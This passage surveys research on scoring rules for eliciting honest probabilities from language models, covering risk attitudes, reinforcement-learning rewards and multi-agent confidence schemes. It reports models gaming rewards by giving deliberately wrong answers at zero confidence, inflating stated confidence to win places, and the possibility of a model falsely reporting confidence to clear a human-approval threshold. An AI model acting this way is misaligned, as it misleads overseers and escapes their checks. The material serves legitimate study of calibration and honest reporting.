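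Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models look risk-neutral because they calculate the expected value and choose the larger number. The certainty equivalent of OpenAI's full-size models rose from 7.6 for GPT-4.1 to 9.5 for GPT-5.6. Older models usually calculated the expected value too, but the story around the gamble more often led them to choose against it. Even among the newest models, though, Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of 13 realistic scenarios, and Opus 5.5 refused to answer so often that the study left it out of the main analysis.

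A model that always maximised expected value would report honestly under the quadratic rule but would report 0 or 1 under the linear rule. GPT-5 did not go to these extremes when a prompt announced absolute error. Although the model versions differ, this is a reason for caution in predicting a model's probability reports from its choices between gambles. When a prompt lists two options with their payoffs, the obvious next step is to compare their expected values. That step is less obvious when a prompt asks for a patient's risk and mentions a scoring rule, and a model may never treat its report as a gamble.

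In the other study, *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's caution carries over from one kind of task to another. They gave six models and 100 people three tasks: steering a drone through wind, assigning an urgency level to a patient, and dividing money among investments. In each task, the model or person rated the danger from 0 to 100 and then made a decision, which they placed on a five-point scale from cautious to aggressive. They measured risk attitude by how aggressive the decisions were at a given danger rating.

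Five of the six models ranked in the same order of caution in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the most aggressive with the drone and the most cautious with patients and investments. With Grok 4 included, the ranking in the drone task had only a weak, statistically insignificant relation to the rankings in the other two. The perfect agreement among the other five is suggestive, but it depends on excluding the one model that didn't fit. The models also covered a narrower range of attitudes than the people did.

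These results are hard to turn into a prediction about scoring rules. The patient task penalised underestimating urgency more than overestimating it, so even a risk-neutral decision-maker would have looked cautious. Sun and colleagues also treated the model's danger rating as its belief, so a model that exaggerated danger in its rating but acted on a lower private estimate would look bold. At most, the study suggests that a more cautious model would shade its probabilities more than a bolder one, and that a model's caution in one setting may help predict its caution in another.

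Earlier results offer a little more evidence. When Schoenegger and colleagues told models about the Brier score, the models moved their forecasts slightly away from 50%, whereas risk aversion would have moved them closer to it. The moderate stakes in Todasco's betting pilot are consistent with caution but don't show that it was the cause, and the stronger models' reports of 25% in *Confidence Bench* may just be a default answer.

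A direct test would use a known probability. The prompt could describe an urn in which eight of the ten balls are red and ask for the probability of drawing a red one. It would offer a quadratic payment of up to $10, then one of up to $10 million, and finally a fixed prize, with the quadratic score setting the chance of winning it. A risk-averse model should report less than 0.8 under the first payment, even less under the second, and 0.8 under the third. A model with a fixed habit would give the same number each time. If reports vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 30 reports under each payment are enough for a shift of 0.05 to reach twice its standard error.

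### Remedies and their conditions

An operator who suspects shading can measure it and correct for it. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009), in *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*, extended the correction to people who do not maximise expected utility. Their method has people report known probabilities under the same scoring rule, so it does not need to assume that people treat gambles and reports alike. This is easy to do with a language model, which can answer hundreds of questions about urns with known contents. But the correction fails wherever different beliefs produce the same report. If a model reports 0.5 for every belief between one third and two thirds, its actual belief cannot be recovered from the report. The urn questions must also use the same currency, stakes and wording as the real ones, since Mikaelson and colleagues found that models' caution changes with currency and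 stakes.

Paying forecasters in chances of winning a prize removes the need to measure their attitudes to risk. Sandroni and Shmaya show that this works when the operator doesn't know the expert's attitude to risk, and apply it to both the Brier score and the Bayesian truth serum. The forecaster must still combine the chances correctly. A model that readily calculates expected values might do this better than the students did, but the results of Danz and colleagues are a reason to test it on known probabilities first. Danz and colleagues also suggest asking coarser questions with starker incentives, such as whether a probability exceeds 30%. This is less promising for language models, because many of them follow stated thresholds poorly.

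If the operator knows the forecaster's utility curve, she can apply its inverse to the score and pay the result. For the square-root forecaster, she would pay the square of the quadratic score. An honest report of 0.8 then earns 0.92 or 0.13, which gives the forecaster a utility of 0.96 or 0.36, so honesty maximises average utility. If she guesses the curve wrong, the payment can encourage dishonest reports. For example, a risk-neutral forecaster with any belief above two thirds would report 1.

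Liu and Saona work out the full set of proper rules for a forecaster with exponential utility, $-e^{-\theta m}$, where $\theta$ measures her risk aversion and the operator knows it. One such rule is

$$s(r,x)=-\frac{1}{\theta}\ln\left[e^{-\theta}+(1-e^{-\theta})(x-r)^2\right].$$

With this payment, she maximizes her expected utility by minimizing her expected squared error, which she does by reporting honestly. For $\theta=2$ and a belief of 0.8, she would report about 0.67 under the ordinary quadratic rule. Under the new rule she reports 0.8 and earns 0.89 if the event occurs and 0.19 if it doesn't. The safe report of 0.5 now pays 0.52 instead of 0.75, so she no longer has an incentive to shift her report toward it.

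This assumes that one value of $\theta$ describes her at the stakes in question, and for language models a value measured at one stake would not hold at much larger ones. On the $10 gamble, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5 gave up 5%, which implies a $\theta$ of about 0.04 per dollar. With the same $\theta$, they would give up almost 50% of a gamble averaging $10,000, yet neither gave up much more than 15% even at $10 million. An operator would have to measure $\theta$ again for each size of payment.

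Liu and Saona also ask which rules stay proper for every level of risk aversion. Such a rule must either ignore the forecaster's report or pay her one fixed amount if the outcome she called more likely occurs and a smaller fixed amount if it doesn't. There is some freedom only when she reports certainty. A rule with two fixed payments reveals which outcome she thinks is more likely, but gives her no reason to report 0.8 rather than 0.6. To get the exact probability from someone whose risk aversion is unknown, the operator has to randomize the payment, as the binarized rule does.

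## Training a model on a scoring rule

A stated payment can fail to elicit honest reports if it doesn't affect the model's answers or if the model is risk-averse. A training reward is less prone to both problems because it directly changes the model's weights to raise the average score.

### From a sampled probability to new weights

Most of the experiments below use a version of *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a form of the training described earlier that compares several sampled responses to the same question. Here each response contains some reasoning and a final probability. The program scores the probability and subtracts the group's average score to get the response's *advantage*. It then adjusts the model's weights to make the text of above-average responses more likely and that of below-average responses less likely.

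Suppose four responses to one question report 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the program scores them with the quadratic rule. The table gives their advantages for each outcome, and their average advantages over many similar questions where the event happens 30% of the time.

| Report | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.34 | +0.26 | +0.08 |
| 0.4 | −0.06 | +0.14 | +0.08 |
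| 0.6 | +0.14 | −0.06 | 0 |
| 0.8 | +0.26 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

When the event happens, the update favours the report of 0.8. Over many similar questions, the updates favour 0.2 and 0.4, which are equally close to the event's frequency of 0.3. Questions are similar if the model can't tell them apart using what it knows and has read. Its best report is therefore the frequency of the event among those questions.

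Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, separate two sources of error when a model also searches for its own evidence. Suppose the articles it finds fit two situations equally well, and all the available articles together would support 0.8 in one and 0.4 in the other. The best report from the evidence in hand is 0.6, and the missing articles add an average of 0.04 to the squared error. Reporting 0.7 instead adds another 0.01. Only the second addition is a reporting error, but training on the score can reduce either one, so a better score after training may come from better research.

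This procedure does not take into account what the model believed beforehand. If a model initially acts as though a certain kind of event is 90% likely, but such events happen 60% of the time, training pushes its report towards 0.6. That is the right number for a user, but it misstates the model's original belief, so the report is honest only if the belief changes too.

The training update can also remove the scoring rule's incentive for honest reports. Standard GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.3 and the model's reports cluster around 0.3. Their scores then spread more than twice as widely when the event happens as when it doesn't, so the division gives the rarer outcome too little weight. By Ye and colleagues' formula, this pulls the reports towards about 0.155. Once they cluster there, the target falls to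 about 0.07, and it keeps falling towards 0 as the reports follow it. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) attributes the overconfidence of models trained this way to the same division, and finds that leaving it out removes nearly all of the bias.

### When a right answer earns points too

A model that answers questions chooses both an answer and a confidence, and a scoring rule for the confidence alone gives it no reason to answer well. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets a perfect score. *Beyond Binary Rewards* therefore adds the score to a point for being right. Write $x$ for 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $r$ for the stated confidence. The reward is

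$$x-(x-r)^2.$$

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model reports it honestly, the expected reward is

$$p\,[1-(1-p)^2]-(1-p)\,p^2=p^2.$$

This rises with $p$, so the model should choose the answer most likely to be right and then report its probability. If the logarithmic rule replaces the quadratic one, the reward becomes $p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which doesn't always rise with $p$. The table compares these rewards with two others, assuming honest reports.

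| Chance of being right | Point plus quadratic | Point plus logarithmic | Point plus double quadratic | Quadratic only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.30 | −0.12 | −0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.20 | −0.23 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.48 | −0.16 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under the logarithmic rule, a model scores better on average by giving an answer it knows is wrong, with a confidence of 0, than by making an honest attempt that has less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger bonus for right answers lowers this threshold but can't eliminate it. With a bonus of five points, it is still about 2%.

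Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, give the general condition that a right answer must never earn less than a wrong one with the same stated confidence. If $f(r)$ and $g(r)$ are the rewards for right and wrong answers at stated confidence $r$, the honest expected reward under a proper rule changes with $p$ at the rate $f(p)-g(p)$, so the condition keeps that reward from falling as $p$ rises. The critical case is a confidence near 0, where the quadratic reward is the same for right and wrong answers, while the logarithmic reward for a right answer falls to minus infinity.

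The quadratic version passes because it can be built from the scores described earlier, which penalize wrong answers. Averaging those scores over all thresholds between 0 and 1 gives exactly half of $x-(x-r)^2$. A better answer scores at least as high as a worse one at every threshold, so it also does on average. Tan and colleagues show that other weightings of the thresholds work too. One of them gives $r$ for a right answer and $r+\ln(1-r)$ for a wrong one, which keeps the logarithmic rule's unlimited penalty for confident errors without letting a model score higher by giving up.

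*Beyond Binary Rewards* tested for this danger in a small game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer "−1" with a confidence of 0. After 10,000 training examples with the quadratic reward, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, predicted correctly 34.4% of the time. With the logarithmic reward, it answered "−1" on nearly every question, with an accuracy of 0 and perfect calibration.

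The logarithmic reward did not cause a collapse on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the quadratic reward. This may be because the prompt in the small game gave the model a way to give up, whereas on HotpotQA it would have had to discover deliberately wrong answers by chance during training. But Tan and colleagues report that models do learn to give up on selected questions in realistic datasets when the reward allows it, so one run without a collapse does not rule out a collapse in other runs.

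### Accuracy, calibration and new tasks

In its main experiment, *Beyond Binary Rewards* trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer it removed. The model reasoned, answered, analysed its uncertainty and stated a confidence. The table shows accuracy and *calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, measured within ten bands of confidence. The new tasks are six other sets of questions on trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

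| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | New tasks, accuracy | New tasks, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model trained to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Point plus quadratic | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Quadratic only | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

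The combined reward almost eliminated the calibration error on the training task and barely reduced accuracy. The model gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones 69% of the time, so it wasn't just lowering its confidence everywhere. For the model trained only on being right, the figure was 50%, which is chance. The reward also reduced calibration error much more than asking the model to think about uncertainty did. Adding that request to the prompt of the model trained only on being right reduced its error from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained on the combined reward had an error of 0.09 without the request.

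The model in the last row had already learned to answer correctly, but when it was then trained on the score alone, it gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Applying the quadratic score only to the text after the answer prevented this, and gave an accuracy of 62.0% and a calibration error of 0.08. A model trained instead with a reward for abstaining had a calibration error of 0.31.

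Calibration carried over only partly to new tasks. The average gap of 21 percentage points was much smaller than 46, but still large. The experimenters also sampled several answers to the same question and added up the model's confidence in each distinct answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total should not exceed 1. It stayed close to 1 on HotpotQA but went above 1 on the new tasks, so the model was still giving high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

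One version trained on mathematics often worked out the right answer to a non-mathematical question in its reasoning, then put a seemingly random number in the answer field because of a formatting habit it acquired in training. The confidence score could not prevent this misreporting. Adding one line to the prompt to warn against it raised accuracy on new tasks from 43.8% to 49.8%.

### Forecasts of real events

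In forecasting, the model's answer is just a probability and the model can't influence the event, so the reward doesn't need to include a point for being right. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 on 10,000 yes/no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, along with news headlines from before each forecast. The reward was the negative squared error between the forecast and the outcome. The model saw each question only once, because repeated passes would teach it the outcomes.

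Designers must also decide how to score a response that contains no readable probability. In training, Turtel and colleagues gave it −1, the same as the worst possible forecast. A milder penalty of 0.25 would have matched a forecast of 50%, but an overconfident model could then improve its score by writing nonsense. For example, a model that reports 0.9 for events that happen half the time has an expected penalty of 0.41. For evaluation, where the score no longer affects the weights, they used the 0.25 penalty.

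Their results show that dividing by the standard deviation can push forecasts toward 0% or 100%. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, only 7.9% were that extreme, though some responses lapsed into gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. The best system combined seven forecasts per question. Its model was trained on another 100,000 generated questions with a related method that subtracts a learned baseline. On 1,265 later questions, the system had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model, 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for market prices. Its calibration error was 0.062, down from 0.089. Some of this gain may come from combining forecasts rather than from the reward.

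In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) compared five rules under otherwise identical settings. They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes/no questions about news events and tested it on 965 others. The five were the quadratic rule, the logarithmic rule, the *spherical rule*, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by $\sqrt{r^2+(1-r)^2}$, and two *Beta rules*, which concentrate the incentive in part of the probability range. Beta(2,8) emphasizes low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) emphasizes probabilities near one half.

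All five are strictly proper, but they differ in how strongly they correct a given error. For each rule, the slope of the expected score is $(p-r)\,w(r)$, where $w(r)$ is the rule's weight at report $r$. The weight is always 2 for the quadratic rule. For the logarithmic rule it is $1/[r(1-r)]$, which is almost three times as large at 0.1 as at 0.5. For Beta(8,8), the weight is more than a thousand times smaller at 0.1 than at 0.5, so a model that reports 0.1 for an event with a probability of 0.05 gets almost no correction.

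In the table, *ranking* is the chance that an event that happened got a higher forecast than one that didn't.

| Training rule | Brier score (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (higher is better) | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 74.1% |
| Quadratic | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 75.1% |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 73.5% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 73.7% |
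| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 73.7% |
| No training | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 72.5% |

Training improved the model under every rule. The quadratic rule gave the best Brier score and ranking, and the logarithmic rule gave the best logarithmic score and calibration. But these results come from one training run per rule. When Turtel and colleagues trained three models with each of these two rules, the logarithmic rule had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), and the two tied on ranking. The logarithmic rule was still better calibrated, with an average error of 0.043 against 0.066, although the runs overlapped. Beta(8,8) did worst on three of the four measures, probably because its incentive is weak at low probabilities and only 28.5% of the test events happened.

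Training shifted the forecasts towards low probabilities under all five rules. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much of the improvement in the Brier score came from less systematic bias, more information about individual events, and less random noise. For both the quadratic and the logarithmic rule, reduced bias accounted for about 60% of the improvement. Much of what the model learned was apparently that the events in such questions usually don't happen. Learning this makes its forecasts more useful, but does not indicate that the model had been hiding a lower estimate.

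### Scoring every possible confidence at once

Sampling a few probabilities per question gives a noisy signal. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid this by scoring the model's probabilities for every confidence it could state. After the model has answered, a program reads the probability $q_i$ that it would next write the number $i$, for each percentage from 0 to 100. The loss is the average quadratic penalty over all of them:

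$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(x-\tfrac{i}{100}\right)^2.$$

Suppose a model writes "90" with probability 0.7 and "50" with probability 0.3. If its answer is wrong, the loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.642, and training makes lower numbers more likely. Li and colleagues prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. If that chance is two thirds, the model should always write "67". Spreading its probability over several numbers to express doubt about its own confidence increases the expected loss.

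The researchers trained three small models on HotpotQA and tested them on that dataset and four others. Two of the models stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 9 instead of as a percentage.

| Model | HotpotQA calibration error, before and after | Average over five datasets, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48, 0.04 | 0.28, 0.11 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68, 0.10 | 0.44, 0.19 |
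| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.63, 0.42 | 0.38, 0.29 |

For Llama, 2,000 examples and about four minutes of training were enough. Qwen remained badly calibrated even on the dataset it was trained on, so using a proper loss does not guarantee that training will get near the loss's optimum. Accuracy changed only slightly in most cases, but Llama's fell from 71.1% to 66.8% on StrategyQA, whose questions require several implicit steps.

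The trained Llama could also rate answers written by GPT-4o. Its average calibration error on them was 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. Llama had no access to GPT-4o's private belief, so it must have learned to judge from a question and an answer how likely the answer was to be right. Its confidence in its own answers may rest largely on the same skill.

### Does the model act on the number?

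Training on a scoring rule addresses one kind of dishonesty. The model that reported 60% for all 100 patients left out information that its diagnoses revealed, and training on the quadratic rule would push it to include that information. But the reward applies to the report, so the model's decisions may not change.

These experiments offer little evidence about the model's own decisions. In the 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues, a simulation used a fixed rule to trade on the forecasts against Polymarket prices, and made $52 on stakes of $433. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a program improved accuracy by using stated confidence to weight votes among several answers. Both results show that the model's forecasts or confidence can be useful to others. A test by Li and colleagues comes closer, because the model itself revised any answer to which it had given less than 50% confidence. The version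 of Qwen trained with ConfTuner gained more accuracy from these revisions than versions trained by other methods. But the prompt included both the confidence and the rule for using it.

Results from models without this training give reasons for doubt. Wang and colleagues found that stated confidence hardly guided whether models answered when wrong answers were penalized. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that, in models that don't reason before answering, stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would later abstain than of whether its answer was right. Training on a scoring rule ties stated confidence more closely to correctness. If the decision to abstain depends on something else, the training could weaken the connection between stated confidence and abstention.

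A direct test would be to ask the model for a probability and a decision in separate contexts, before and after training, with stated penalties for each kind of error. Suppose training lowers the model's report on some patient from 0.8 to 0.3, and the penalties make "yes" the better answer only when the probability is above 0.5. If the model still answers "yes" for such patients as often as before, its behaviour still fits a belief near 0.8, and its new report would be less honest than the old one, though more accurate.

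## Reports that decide more than the score

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.7. The operator pays her by the quadratic rule and adds a bonus if her report is at least 0.8. Without the bonus, an honest report earns 0.79 on average and a report of 0.8 earns 0.78, so any bonus above 0.01 makes the false report more profitable. This is true even if she is risk-neutral, because the bonus changes the average payment.

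A bonus of size $B$ makes it worthwhile to exaggerate by up to $\sqrt{B}$. With a bonus of 0.04, anyone whose belief lies between 0.6 and 0.8 does best to report exactly 0.8. If the operator multiplies the score by 100 and leaves the bonus alone, the range shrinks to beliefs between 0.78 and 0.8. No multiplier removes the range entirely, because the loss from an exaggeration is proportional to its square, so a small enough exaggeration always loses less than the bonus adds.

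Operators create such a bonus whenever they use the report to assign work, grant permission, inform the public or pick a winner, though few would offer one openly.

### Competing for a place

When several language models work on a task together, a program may use their stated confidence to decide whose contributions to pass on. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied six models competing for two places on each of 200 web-search queries. They treated each model's initial confidence in its contribution as its belief, then described a payment and asked for a final confidence. In the table, the shift is relative to a second request that mentioned no payment. The last column covers models whose initial confidence was below the cutoff for a place.

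| Payment described | Average shift in confidence | Moved above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| Benefit for winning a place | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| The same benefit plus a quadratic score | +0.070 | 51.6% |

Models responded much more strongly here than when a prompt only announced a scoring rule. One likely reason is that a benefit for winning a place makes it obvious which way shifting the report would help, while working that out from a scoring rule takes some calculation.

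The quadratic score reduced the exaggeration even though exaggerating was still profitable. A place was worth 1 unit and the quadratic penalty can never exceed 1, so a model that maximised its payment would still have moved its report above the cutoff. Mentioning a score for accuracy may have worked as a reminder to be accurate.

Boutilier's 2011 remedy is to deduct the value of the place from the winner's payment. Winning then brings no net benefit, so the proper score alone determines the best report. Zhou and colleagues call this compensated scoring and build on it with *audited pivot scoring*. A model that wins a place receives a credit if its contribution turns out to be relevant. It is also charged the value that the displaced model claimed to offer.

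Suppose there is one place, a rival reports 0.75, and a model believes its own contribution is relevant with probability 0.7. If the model reports 0.8, it wins the place. Under audited pivot scoring, its credit is then worth 0.70 on average and its charge is 0.75, so it loses 0.05 on average, plus another 0.01 on the quadratic score. Under compensated scoring, it would lose only the 0.01. Zhou and colleagues prove that honesty is the unique best report under audited pivot scoring, whatever the other models report.

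Both schemes require knowing which contributions were relevant, and checking them all may be expensive. The platform therefore audits each contribution with a fixed probability, including those that won no place, and divides the resulting payment by that probability. With a 30% chance of an audit, a contribution that scores 0.91 earns 3.03 if audited and nothing otherwise, which still averages 0.91. Auditing less often makes payments more volatile. With 10% audits, the variance of payments was about 15 times as high as with full audits, and 54% of queries had no audit.

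To test the schemes, Zhou and colleagues gave the models a tool that listed the expected payment for each possible report, calculated from the initial confidence. The models still chose their own reports.

| Scheme | Average gap between report and initial confidence | Moved above the cutoff | Places went as under honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic score only | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Compensated scoring | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
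| Audited pivot scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Both remedies worked well here, and the simpler one assigned the places correctly more often. But this success was mostly due to the tool, since a model only had to pick the report with the largest number beside it. There are no results for either remedy without the tool.

Support for the extra credit and charge comes from simulations in which a program chose the reports. When the program's estimates of the payments contained errors, the allocation was correct 41.0% of the time under compensated scoring and 59.7% under audited pivot scoring. Both schemes also depend on the operator knowing what a place is worth to the model. When she misjudged this value by 5%, the share of correct allocations fell from 100% to about 15% under compensated scoring and 46.5% under audited pivot scoring. The part of the value left uncompensated acts as a small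 bonus, which is enough to distort reports near the cutoff.

### Confidence as permission to act

An operator may let a model act on its own when its stated confidence is above a threshold and require human approval otherwise. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* proves that such a model cannot be *helpful*, *calibrated* and *autonomous* all at once if the most useful action sometimes has a chance of success below that threshold. A helpful model always picks the most useful action, a calibrated model always reports that action's true chance of success, and an autonomous model never has to wait for approval.

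Suppose a model that proposes a change to a program has to wait unless it reports at least a 0.8 chance that the change will work. If the best available change has a 0.7 chance of working, a model that proposes it and reports honestly has to wait. The model can avoid waiting by falsely reporting 0.8, or by proposing a smaller, less useful change that has a 0.9 chance of working.

Stated this way, the theorem does little more than restate the purpose of a threshold. It predicts behaviour only if the model is also rewarded for acting without approval. If that reward is worth $B$ in units of the quadratic score, the model gains by inflating its report from its belief $p$ to the threshold $t$ whenever $B>(t-p)^2$, as in the bonus example. In an experiment with 540 configurations, a program picked the best of several sampled responses, and the results confirmed all five of the paper's predictions.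 Because a program made the selection, this is evidence about the effect of selection, not about whether models want autonomy.

The theorem also depends on a strict definition of calibration, under which every report must equal the true probability. Suppose half of a model's tasks have a 0.95 chance of success and the other half have a 0.7 chance. If the model reports 0.825 every time, it clears the threshold on every task, and 82.5% of its actions succeed. It is then helpful, autonomous and calibrated in the ordinary sense, so the impossibility result no longer holds. But the threshold no longer screens out any tasks, and an audit that compares average confidence with average success would not reveal this.

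Another assumption is that the operator cares about honest reports for their own sake. She may care only about approving the right actions, in which case she can raise the approval threshold to allow for exaggeration. Suppose she wants to approve actions with at least a 0.8 chance of success, and acting alone is worth 0.01 to the model. She sets the threshold at 0.9. A model that believes 0.8 is just willing to report 0.9, while one that believes 0.79 would lose 0.0121 by doing so and reports honestly. She approves exactly the right actions, although the model reports falsely whenever its belief is between 0.8 and 0.9. This works only if she knows how much acting alone is worth to the model, if that value is the same for every task, and if it is no more than 0.04. Above that, some models with beliefs below 0.8 would be willing to report 1.

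The paper proposes two ways to keep the reports honest. One is to bind the model to a rule that hands uncertain tasks to a competent person, and someone must enforce that rule. The other is to have a separate model report the confidence and to train it only on the scoring rule, so that approval doesn't affect its reward. This second model must have as much information about the task as the one that acts. Detecting inflated reports after the fact is slow. By the paper's bound, about 600 outcomes are enough to detect an exaggeration of 0.1 with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of a miss.

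### Forecasts that change the event

A published forecast can change the event it describes, as in the example of the newspaper whose readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If $f(r)$ is the probability of a bank run after the newspaper publishes the forecast $r$, the expected quadratic score is

$$1-f(r)\,(1-r)^2-[1-f(r)]\,r^2.$$

Suppose readers react strongly, so that $f(r)=0.05+0.9r$.

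| Published forecast | Probability of a run afterwards | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Only the forecast of 0.5 matches the probability that results from it, which makes it what Oesterheld and colleagues call a *fixed point*. Here it has the lowest expected score of any forecast, because it leaves the outcome as uncertain as possible. A forecast of 1 scores well because it makes the run nearly certain, but it still overstates the probability. A forecast of 0 has the same expected score and would probably have saved the bank.

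A weaker influence also distorts the report. If $f(r)=0.2+0.4r$, the fixed point is one third, and forecasting it gives an expected score of 0.78. A forecast of 0 gives a higher expected score, 0.80, even though a run then happens one time in five.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a different proper rule can help with yes/no questions. If the forecast's influence is limited, some rules bring the best report as close as desired to a fixed point. With three or more outcomes, this is impossible in general. To see how the yes/no case works, let $G$ be the curve of an honest forecaster's expected pay when she cannot affect the event. Wherever the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, it satisfies

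$$r-f(r)=f'(r)\,\frac{G'(r)}{G''(r)}.$$

The gap is small if the curve bends sharply relative to its slope. With $G(r)=e^{8r}$ and the weaker influence, the gap is 0.4/8 = 0.05, so the model reports 0.42 and a run has a probability of 0.37. But this rule corrects an error near 1 about 3,000 times as strongly as the same error near 0.

A simpler option, if the operator doesn't need to publish every forecast, is to keep some of them secret at random, ask for the probability of a run if the forecast stays secret, and score only the secret forecasts.

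### Contests with one winner

When a contest rewards only the best score, a forecaster can gain by reporting a more extreme probability than she believes. Suppose ten forecasters predict a single toss of a fair coin, and the one with the best quadratic score wins a prize. If all ten report 0.5, each has a 10% chance of winning. If one of them reports 0.51 for heads instead, she wins whenever the coin lands heads, which is half the time. A rival can then beat her when the coin lands heads by reporting 0.52, and so on towards 1. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* cites Witkowski and co-workers (2023), who show this push towards extreme reports in forecasting competitions.

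Asking more questions limits the exaggeration but doesn't remove the motive for it. With 20 independent tosses, someone who reports 0 or 1 every time has less than a 1% chance of beating nine honest rivals. But if she reports 0.51 or 0.49 on each toss, she has a 41% chance of winning, because she only needs to lean the right way on at least 11 of them. More questions also help less when they aren't independent. A hundred questions that all depend on one election are closer to a single toss, so a leaderboard built on them may put a reckless forecaster first.

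The operator can restore the incentive for honesty by drawing the winner at random. With $n$ forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, she gives each one a chance of

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1+\text{own score}-\text{average score of the others}\right).$$

These chances add up to 1, and each rises in proportion to the forecaster's own score. If she faces nine honest rivals on a single fair coin toss, reporting 1 now lowers her chance from 10% to 7.5%.

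### Letting models stake their influence

Combining forecasts raises a similar problem, because an operator who gives more weight to confident models rewards them for sounding confident. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, propose a scheme called WALLA that separates the two. Each model gives a prediction and a stake $w$, and the stake sets its weight in the combined forecast. Once the answer is known, the model receives

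$$w\,(s-b-c\,w),$$

where $s$ is its own score under a proper rule, $b$ is a benchmark based only on the other models' reports, and $c$ is a constant chosen by the operator.

For any positive stake, the prediction affects this payment only through $s$, so the honest prediction is best whatever the other models do. This makes honesty a *dominant strategy*. The best stake is the model's expected advantage $s-b$ divided by $2c$, or zero if that advantage is negative. With $c=0.5$, a model with an expected score of 0.79 against a benchmark of 0.69 should stake 0.10. The term $cw^2$ limits the stake, as the rising fee does when it turns an even-odds bet into the quadratic rule. Without it, the best stake would be the largest possible for any positive expected advantage.

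If the benchmark $b$ is the average of the other models' scores, a model can make a risk-free profit when those models disagree. Suppose two others have equal stakes and report 0.4 and 0.8. A report of 0.6 beats their average quadratic score by 0.04 whether or not the event happens. If $b$ is instead the score of their average forecast, this profit disappears, but a model can sometimes gain when a rival's forecast improves. With either benchmark, the operator may have to subsidise the scheme, by at most 0.5 per question if scores run from 0 to 1 and $c=0.5$.

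Luo and colleagues tested WALLA with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They kept the models' predictions fixed and trained only a small network for each model to set that model's stake. The table shows accuracy with the first kind of benchmark. The central method uses every model's internal activity, which WALLA does not need. In the last row, four copies of one model answer medical research questions, and only one copy receives the relevant abstract.

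| Test | Equal weights | Best single model | WALLA | Central method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 76.5% | 79.8% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.2% | 87.2% | 86.8% | 87.1% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 87.4% | 90.4% | 89.9% | 90.4% |
| PubMedQA, one informed copy | 71.7% | 87.6% | 87.0% | 87.8% |

WALLA clearly beat equal weighting and came close to the central method, but it beat the best single model only on MedMCQA. The stakes were useful but not optimal. On MMLU, all four models lost money on average, although they would have lost nothing by staking zero.

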